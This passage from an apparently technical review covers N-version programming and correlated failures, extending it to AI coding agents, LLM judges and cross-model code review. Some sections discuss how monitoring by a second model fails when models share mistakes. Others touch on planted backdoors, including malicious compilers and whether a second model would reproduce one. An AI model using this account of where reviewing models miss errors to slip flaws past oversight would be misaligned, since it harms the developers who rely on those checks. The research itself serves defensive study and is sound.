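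Hatton also claimed that voting's advantage over a single program grows as the required reliability rises. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested this claim on old data in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. They first removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time to imitate a better development process. Voting's advantage fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, but reached 92-fold after fifteen. They read this uneven rise as support for Hatton.

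The NASA programs showed the opposite pattern. In the operating condition where single versions failed least often, on about 0.004% of inputs, voting only halved the failures. In a condition where they failed on about 0.6%, voting reduced failures 64-fold. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and a change in operating conditions is not a change in programming quality. They conclude that dependence between versions can rise or fall as the versions improve, and that nobody can tell in advance which will happen. This undercuts Hatton's claim that diversity is always worthwhile, though it may still often be.

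### When somebody chooses the flaw

Both models average over the inputs seen in ordinary use and the mistakes programmers tend to make. A saboteur chooses both the flaw and the input that triggers it, so neither model describes the danger from sabotage.

*A Fault Tolerance Approach to Computer Viruses* (1988), by Mark Joseph and Avizienis, nevertheless proposed N-version methods as a defence against viruses and malicious compilers. A virus is code that copies itself into other programs, and a compiler translates the code that programmers write into a form that a computer can run. A malicious compiler particularly threatens N-version programming because it could add the same backdoor to every version it compiles, however different their authors were. (Diverse double-compiling, a later technique, uses a second compiler to look for such a backdoor.) Joseph's dissertation, *Architectural issues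 in fault-tolerant, secure computing systems* (1988), examined more broadly how far methods for tolerating accidental faults can also protect against deliberate ones. It also considered how a computer's security may decline as its fault tolerance does.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that such methods can be analysed with probabilities, though many security specialists doubted this because attackers act on purpose. People once had the same doubt about software faults, since a faulty program fails every time it receives the same input under the same conditions. But its users still can't predict when that input will arrive. Similarly, the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take, and the attacker doesn't know everything about the system. Probability here expresses a degree of belief, not an observed frequency.

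They admit that the numbers are harder to get for attacks. There is enough data to forecast vandalism by large crowds, but almost none to forecast a single attack by a hostile government. Attackers who discover a hole may also use it intensively until somebody closes it, so the rate of attacks before the discovery doesn't predict the rate afterwards.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether duplicate systems are harder to defeat than a single one depends on the attack. They are answering another common objection, that an attacker who can defeat one system can defeat two copies of it just as easily. Their example is the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. The service can keep going as long as one of them works. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs about 13 times the effort needed for one. If all the servers run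 software with the same defect, breaking into all of them takes little more effort than breaking into one. If one corrupted server can subvert the rest, having 13 gives the attacker more places to start.

Defenders can use different degrees of diversity. They can keep the servers or programming teams apart, which at best produces independence. They can force differences, for example by requiring different algorithms, in the hope that the weaknesses will fall in different places. Or, if they know which threats each defence handles badly, they can choose a second defence that is strong against those threats. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity. They observe that designers of multi-version software have rarely tried it, but they see a role for it in security, because defenders can often identify general categories of attack. *N-Variant Systems*, a later paper by Cox, Evans and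 colleagues, describes a security design that automatically generates variants of a program so that an attacker has to compromise all of them with the same input.

The attackers in Littlewood and Strigini's cases come from outside, and the paper does not discuss a programmer who plants a flaw in one of the versions. Its closest case to the review of suspect code is a pair of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer or network for signs of an attack. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses attack x, and θ_B(x) the chance that B misses it. If the detectors do not influence each other, the chance that both miss the next attack follows Littlewood and Miller's formula, including the covariance term. The two detectors with the best individual scores are therefore not always the best pair.

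Nobody can know θ for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini suggest sorting attacks into types and measuring each detector on each type. If at least one detector's chance of a miss is about the same for all attacks within a type, the covariance within that type disappears, and

P(both miss) = Σ P(type i) × P(A misses type i) × P(B misses type i).

In this invented example, A and B have opposite weaknesses except for one rare type of attack that both handle badly.

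| Type of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| All attacks | 100% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 6.5% |

Each detector misses 31.2% of attacks. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 9.7% of attacks, but the pair misses only 6.5%. This result depends on type 3 attacks staying rare, and Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix. If attackers all switched to type 3, the pair would miss 81%. An average score over today's attacks would not show this, which is one reason Littlewood and Strigini want testers to report results for each type of attack separately.

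## The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows why programs fail together if some inputs are harder than others, but only an experiment can show whether the same inputs are hard for different AI models. Two groups ran such experiments in 2026. Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's missile specification to coding agents. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. In both experiments, programs from different models failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, although mixing models still helped.

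### The missile specification again

Ron and colleagues used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode, five tools that let a model write files, run programs and correct its own work. Each tool ran its own set of models, 23 in all. Every model wrote the missile program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which makes 69 combinations of agent, model and language. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs, and the comparison function that the students had to use, but no suggested algorithm.

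As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 of the 69 did. The agent never delivered the required program in 12 of the other 21 cases, while five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. All six of Cursor's programs passed, compared with eight of Gemini's 15. Python programs passed most often (18 of 23) and Pascal programs least often (13 of 23). Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to repair a rejected program.

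The 48 programs then processed the same million random inputs. Ron and colleagues compared all 241 results for each input with those of a reference program, which they had written in Python and checked with 82 tests. Twenty-seven programs matched the reference program on every input. The other 21 each failed on at least ten inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

On average, a program failed on 387 inputs, compared with 702 in 1986. That doesn't prove that AI models program better than people. Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson did, perhaps because Knight and Leveson's programmers were students.

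### How often the failures coincided

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson used is z = 29.2, far beyond what chance could explain. Shape of Code points out that this statistic is unreliable when failure rates are close to zero, but the gap between 429 and 115 is too large for that to matter.

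Coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio understates how correlated the agents' programs were, because one of them failed on 10,469 inputs and would often fail alongside another by chance. The published counts imply that this program accounts for about three quarters of the coincident failures expected under independence. Without it, only about 31 would be expected, but all 429 observed ones would remain. The results for single languages confirm that the correlation was stronger than the overall ratio suggests. The 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than three would be expected under independence.

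Ron and colleagues also calculated a correlation, φ, for each pair of programs. It equals 1 if both programs fail on exactly the same inputs and is close to 0 if their failures overlap no more than expected by chance. φ is undefined if either program never failed, so it could be calculated for only 210 of the 1,128 pairs. The table's figures for pairs in the same language were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

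| Pairs of programs | All pairs | Measurable pairs | Pairs with identical failures | Identical failures as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 367 | 64 | 40 | 10.9% |
| Different languages | 761 | 146 | 81 | 10.6% |
| Same agent | 221 | 52 | 34 | 15.4% |
| Different agents | 907 | 158 | 87 | 9.6% |

Changing the language made almost no difference. Changing the agent reduced the share of pairs with identical failures by about a third, but the failures were still identical in 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs had them. Each agent ran its own models, so changing the agent also changed the model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also included only one program from each combination, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

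These counts fit only if sixteen of the 21 failing programs failed on exactly the same inputs and two others matched each other. The voting results, described below, imply that the sixteen each failed on 419 inputs and that two more programs failed on those inputs and others. In all, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

That gives an estimate of what regeneration would have achieved here. If the first program is one of the 18, a second program picked at random from the remaining 47 has a 17 in 47 (36%) chance of sharing the weakness. In the other 64% of cases, comparing the two programs would expose the problem if someone tried one of the 419 inputs.

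### The wrong circle

Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen launch conditions. Both require the program to decide whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three points and compare its radius with the limit. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

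The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise, the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred halfway along the long side, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

Flat triangles are common, but the programs seldom failed, probably because, as Bishop pointed out, misjudging one group of echoes has no effect if another group satisfies the condition. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance test was unlikely to catch this fault.

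The failures of the circumcircle programs overlapped much more than those of the four student programs with the cosine fault, probably because the wrong formula gives the same wrong radius however the rest of the program works.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis of the circle fault doesn't fit this explanation well, because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle is not ambiguous. The fault looks more like the result of the poor grasp of geometry that Knight and Leveson found in some of their students. A smaller group of failures does come from an ambiguity in the specification, which leaves unclear whether a program should measure the angle between two lines from the inside or the outside. As with the cosines, the choice matters only in borderline cases, where the comparison function's tolerance can lead to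 different answers.

Other faults included measuring the distance to a line segment when the condition called for the distance to the whole line, and leaving out checks on whether a condition applied. Every agent except Codex produced at least one accepted program with failures.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted how often a majority of each group failed. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group.

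These results follow almost entirely from the shared weakness. In 31% of groups, at least two of the three programs have it, and these groups each fail on 419 inputs. Nearly all the other groups never fail, because two sound programs outvote the third. Voting therefore removed the failures that only one program had, including thousands from the worst program, but not the failures that a majority shared.

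If the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. Voting reduced failures only by a factor of three, compared with nineteen for the students' programs. As a result, an average group of the students' programs failed less often than an average group of the agents' programs, even though the students' programs failed more often individually. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, but it shows that more reliable programs don't necessarily make a more reliable group.

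Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with agents "a useful engineering strategy". An operator using only Codex would have done even better, because none of its eleven accepted programs failed. But to know that, the operator would have needed a trusted reference program, which voting does not require.

### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

A single specification can't show how common shared failures are across tasks. Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 contest problems and discarded those that were too hard, too easy or too short, along with a few that had several valid answers. Twelve models attempted each of the remaining 224 problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model gave five answers for every combination of problem,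 language and prompt, for about 200,000 programs in all.

Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge-case tests, including the largest permitted inputs and unusual structures. The correct outputs came from human-written solutions. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as an operator would screen versions before using them.

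To measure overlap, they compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least one test. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, and the failures fall on the tests at random, they should share

F₁F₂ / T

failures on average. The similarity score is the number of shared failures above this average, divided by the standard deviation. A score of 0 means that the programs share as many failures as chance predicts. With ten tests, two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3.

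The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if failures were independent. Pairs of programs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model. Changing the prompt lowered the score by only 0.03, so even asking for an unconventional solution barely reduced shared failures.

Some pairs of models were much better than others. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. Stronger models generally failed in more distinctive ways, but several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

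On edge cases, the average score rose to 3.39, and the gap between same-model and different-model pairs widened to 0.78. The rise in the average overstates how much more correlated the failures were, because the highest possible score increases with the number of tests, from 3 with ten tests to about 4.4 with 21. The wider gap still suggests that repeating one model is a particularly weak safeguard for difficult inputs.

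### Redundancy effectiveness

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the benefit of voting these shared failures destroy. They count a program as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, and a group as correct only if a majority of its members passes each test. Redundancy effectiveness is the gain from voting divided by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

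effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability alone).

For example, suppose three programs each fail two of ten tests, so none is correct alone. If their failures fall on the tests at random, a majority passes any given test with probability 0.896 and passes all ten with probability 0.896¹⁰, or about 0.33. Voting should then give correct results on all ten tests for about a third of such groups, but it can't do so for any group in which all three programs fail the same two tests.

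Across all problems, reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, groups of five would have reached roughly 0.95. How much grouping helped depended mainly on whether the programs came from the same model.

| Programs in the group | Effectiveness with three versions | Effectiveness with five versions |
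|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

All twelve models benefited more from being combined with other models than from being repeated, though the choice of partner also mattered. With five versions, effectiveness reached 0.69 when GPT-OSS was paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It was negative when two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen model, were paired, which means voting made the pair worse than its average member.

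No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. A weaker second model can overrule a stronger one when the stronger one is right. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest available model by itself before paying for several. That advice doesn't apply to flagging disagreements, because a weaker second model can help there without overruling the first.

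The researchers also examined about 650 partly correct programs from fifteen problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs produced 16 different patterns of failure, though most came from a single mistake. The task was to work out how values on a grid were connected, but the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of where the values were. In another problem, programs worked through a long calculation step by step when a direct formula existed, and they ran out of time on large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none.

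Failing on different inputs is therefore weak evidence that two programs contain different mistakes. But when comparing outputs, which inputs each program fails on matters more than why it fails. Comparison can expose even a shared conceptual mistake if the programs fail on different inputs.

### Disagreement as a warning

Even where voting gains little, disagreements between regenerated programs can still warn of errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how often this works when a single model writes several programs for the same task. If each input has only one correct output, two programs that disagree cannot both be right, so the probability of a disagreement is at most twice the probability that a given program is wrong.

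Each of 16 models wrote ten programs per task for two standard sets of short Python tasks. Disagreement among a model's programs exposed about two thirds of the tasks on which that model had made errors. On the remaining third, the programs agreed in every comparison despite being wrong. For GPT-4o, comparing two programs exposed 33% to 40% of the tasks with errors, comparing ten exposed about 70%, and comparing fifty exposed just over 80%. In theory, the method produces no false positives, but this assumes that every task has one correct behaviour, which real specifications often don't guarantee.

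Using a different model can expose errors that the first model repeats. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a code translation project in which developers tried a second model to save money. The second model disagreed with the first on one unit of code, which led the developers to find an error in a translation they had already accepted. The paper concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and habits, but that disagreement is a strong reason to look more closely.

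Choosing the most common answer can be a mistake. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, gave 525 bugs from Java projects to ten fairly small models. The best model fixed 112, and the ten together fixed 205. The researchers then picked ten candidate fixes for each bug and counted the bug as solved if at least one passed the tests. Picking the candidates most similar to the rest solved at most 25 bugs, while picking varied candidates solved up to 167. They call this the "popularity trap". This measure favours variety, because ten near-copies give fewer chances of success than ten different attempts. The worst results also came from comparing the text of the programs rather than their outputs, so they don't show that majority voting does equally badly.

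An earlier project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), used disagreement between versions of a function to catch faults introduced by a compiler. GPT-4o rewrote each of 30 small C functions, producing ten versions in C and ten in Go. Of the 600 versions, 170 passed a formal check that they behaved exactly like the originals. Many others passed the ordinary tests but not this check, in some cases because the checking tool couldn't process them. The resulting program runs the original and rewritten functions together and stops if any of them disagree. When tested on three known compiler bugs, it stopped each time instead of giving a wrong answer.

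Unlike regeneration, Galápagos starts from existing code and accepts only equivalent copies. If the original function contains a backdoor, every accepted copy will behave the same way when somebody triggers it.

### Limits of the two experiments

Ron and colleagues studied only one specification, which is full of geometry. It has also been public for decades, so the models may have learned from earlier attempts at it, including faulty ones. A single common mistake determined most of the results, and a different specification might have led to no such mistake, or to several.

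Nogueira and colleagues covered many more tasks, but these were short contest problems, and they left out those that the models found very easy or very hard. Most of the models were small or old even when the study appeared. The researchers excluded the largest ones partly because of cost, and they acknowledge that any selection of models may be outdated within months. In their data, stronger models had more distinctive failures, but it would be risky to assume that this continues with newer models.

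They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because the problems are precise and have one correct answer, whereas real projects add ambiguity that can mislead every model. This is plausible for mistakes that come from the specification. But models may have learned standard solutions to contest problems from the same sources, and larger projects might leave more room for different designs. Neither experiment tested whether models' mistakes are more independent on contest problems than on real projects.

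The results also give no simple rule for choosing models that fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that having different vendors is weak evidence that models are independent, and recommends testing each pair of models on known flaws.

Both experiments measured only accidental faults. The researchers did not ask any model to hide a flaw, and neither the random missile inputs nor the contest tests were designed to find a secret trigger. The shared circle fault shows that models can make the same mistake without coordinating, but the 36% chance of finding it in a second program is not an estimate of how often a second model would reproduce a backdoor.

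## How often different language models make the same mistake

The coding experiments covered one missile specification and 224 contest problems. Standard test questions provide far more data on how often two models make the same mistake, because hundreds of models have answered them. On these questions, even models from different companies give the same wrong answer much more often than chance predicts.

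### Allowing for accuracy

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% of them even if their errors are independent. One remedy is to count how often the models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. If a question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

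That measure ignores how often both models are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that takes this into account, called κp:

κp = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Language models can assign a probability to each option instead of just picking one. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew an answer according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For chance agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right answer, and let every question have m options. Then

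chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both give the same wrong answer, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. κp is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model is right on 80. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, with the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. If each chosen answer is assigned a probability of 1, observed agreement is 0.76 and chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 ≈ 0.653, so κp ≈ 0.107/0.347 ≈ 0.31.

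| Measure | In the example | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, right or wrong | 76% | 65% |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 33% |
| Correlation between errors (φ) | 0.38 | 0 |
| κp | 0.31 | 0 |

If the second model checks the first by answering the same questions, it will miss 6 of the first model's 20 mistakes. It would miss only one or two if the two models' errors were independent.

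Models choose some wrong answers more often than others because some are more tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found that different models' wrong answers coincide up to 3.2 times as often as κp's chance term assumes. Two models can therefore have a high κp without being unusually alike, because most models choose the same tempting wrong answer. The distinction matters for explaining the overlap, but not for someone relying on the second model to catch mistakes. In Eckhardt and Lee's statistical model, hard inputs are likewise enough to make independently written programs fail together.

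### What more than 350 models got wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which Stanford runs, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random. Almost every pair of models agreed on errors more often than expected by chance.

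These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites figures from Kim's group in which pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of all questions on Helm and 17.7% on Hugging Face.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much different factors contributed to agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer, 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, and 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, agreement was about 13 points higher for two models with that level of accuracy, but only 2 points higher for models from the same developer.

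Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes for no obvious reason. Google's Text-Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so an operator who picked them as a diverse pair would have gained almost nothing from adding the second model. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

Errors in the answer key can exaggerate the overlap, especially among accurate models. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Chance can similarly exaggerate the overlap between forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, with error defined as the forecast minus the outcome. If all three models give an event a 30% chance and it happens,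 they all have the same large error, even if 30% was a reasonable forecast.

### Judges that share the mistakes they are judging

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right. The 8,707 questions also existed in multiple-choice form, so the researchers could separately measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

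All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity (κp). Part of this correlation arises because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges. But after allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

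Kim and colleagues tested a simpler kind of judging, in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the mistake as correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

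Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer to each of the 1,000 questions was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

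k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, and the published figures imply that they all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these. Someone who reviewed only the questions on which the judges disagreed would have caught the other 22.

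Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people to measure how hard each question was, and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on these questions. Some questions could still be hard for models but easy for people. When every judge got a question wrong, about half of the mistakes came from reporting a contradiction where most people saw none, which looks more like a shared tendency than an effect of difficulty.

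### Whether internal states give a more independent check

Two models could write the same wrong answer for different reasons. If so, their internal activity might give a more independent check than their text. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model judged whether the claims in a fixed set were true. The researchers compared its yes-or-no answers with those of a probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones.

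They measured false agreement, which occurs when both models, or both probes, accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is how much correlation adds. With an error rate of 20% for each model and a correlation of 0.375, the formula gives 4% + 6% = 10%, the share of questions that both models got wrong in the earlier example.

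Because models tend to answer "yes" too often, the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that the written answers accepted as many claims as the probes did. These are the averages for one of their two types of probe.

| | Written answers | Internal states |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
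| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Reading internal states reduced shared errors by making each check more accurate, not by making the checks more independent. With the other type of probe, false agreement fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, but the correlation between errors rose by 0.12. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and the models were given no extra training. Even so, disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors.

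Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the first type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the second. False agreement barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, which supports Ghanem's advice to test each pair.

Testing whether two models make the same mistakes normally requires questions with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by asking models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. For written answers, this check detected between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the set of claims. It misses cases where both models accept the false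 claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

Tieman and Markou tried to use the way models write to predict which ones would make the same mistakes. They asked 38 models 100 open-ended questions and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, correcting for length and how often each character appears. Text compresses well when it repeats patterns, so a large improvement suggests that the models build their answers in similar ways. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the link was modest (an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning).

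Choosing models for diversity had a small benefit. Groups of five that scored high on diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit was small partly because there is little diversity even among models from 20 providers.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, as measured by κp. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubted that difficulty explained the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers warned that models' mistakes may become more alike just as people find them harder to spot and rely more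 on other models to catch them.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a different measure, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of κp. But some of the rise is almost inevitable, because a model that guesses makes random mistakes, which match another model's only by chance. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, models usually converged on the same wrong answer, but in Amharic, where they did little better than guessing, their errors were spread almost evenly across the types of wrong answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same κp can represent very different underlying correlations at different levels of accuracy, so the scale may also distort comparisons.

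Evidence from newer models is mixed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen argues that the strongest models increasingly fail together on open-ended tasks. The 5.2% figure supports the claim that the strongest models fail on some of the same problems, but it covers strong and weak models together at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the overlap is growing.

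*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense, seems to show the opposite, but its measure of overlap does not adjust for accuracy. Among its twelve models, the weaker ones overlapped most in the questions they failed, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. The test measured overlap as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed. By this measure, weak models would look more alike even if all errors were independent. For example, two models that each fail 80% of questions at random would have an overlap of 67%, compared with 5% for two that each fail 10%.

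That objection does not apply to Nogueira and colleagues' finding that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways on contest problems, because the study's similarity score takes accuracy into account. The stronger models' code also looked less like other models' code. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that strong models handle a problem's particular constraints, while weaker ones resort to generic solutions.

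### From test questions to code

These studies measured different things, so their findings may not conflict. Kim's and Goel's groups counted how often models chose the same answer from a short list, which may include a wrong option that most models pick, whereas a program can be wrong in countless ways. Nogueira and colleagues also compared only programs that had passed some basic tests, and a strong model's remaining faults may be more unusual than a weak model's. Strong models could therefore fail at the same tasks but produce programs that fail on different inputs.

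When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing possible answers, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7% of them. Most of this overlap did not show up in the multiple-choice version of the questions, perhaps because some models picked the right option by luck. On programming tasks that Chen graded by running the code, all the models failed on the same 7.9%. These figures include every case where all the models were wrong, whether or not they made the same mistake.

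The results for fixed claims probably apply more directly to code review than to regeneration. A reviewer judging whether a function is sound can give only two verdicts, so two wrong reviewers must agree, whereas two wrong regenerated programs may still give different outputs.

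## One model reviewing another's code for ordinary bugs

Studies that use test questions show that models make many of the same mistakes, but they don't measure how many bugs a reviewing model finds in real code. Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) explains that a model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that this reviewer and the code generator are part of the same Codex model. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive, but developers can't react to bugs that the reviewer missed.

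Switching to a different model for review may change both how well the reviewer finds bugs and which kinds it tends to miss. Experiments published in 2026 give some idea of how much each difference matters for ordinary bugs, meaning those the writing model did not try to hide.

### Swapping the writer and the reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The problems were too new for either model to have memorised the solutions in training. Each model drafted a solution to every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return either the unchanged draft or a corrected version, which was checked for correctness against hidden tests.

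| Writer | Reviewer | Correct programs | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but GPT-5.5 significantly worsened Opus 4.7's drafts. The two cross-model results, 89.7% and 82.8%, did not differ significantly.

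GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts raised the number of correct programs from 83 to 98, and Opus 4.7's review raised it to 104, so most of the improvement did not require a different model. Xiang and colleagues do not report whether the difference of six programs is significant.

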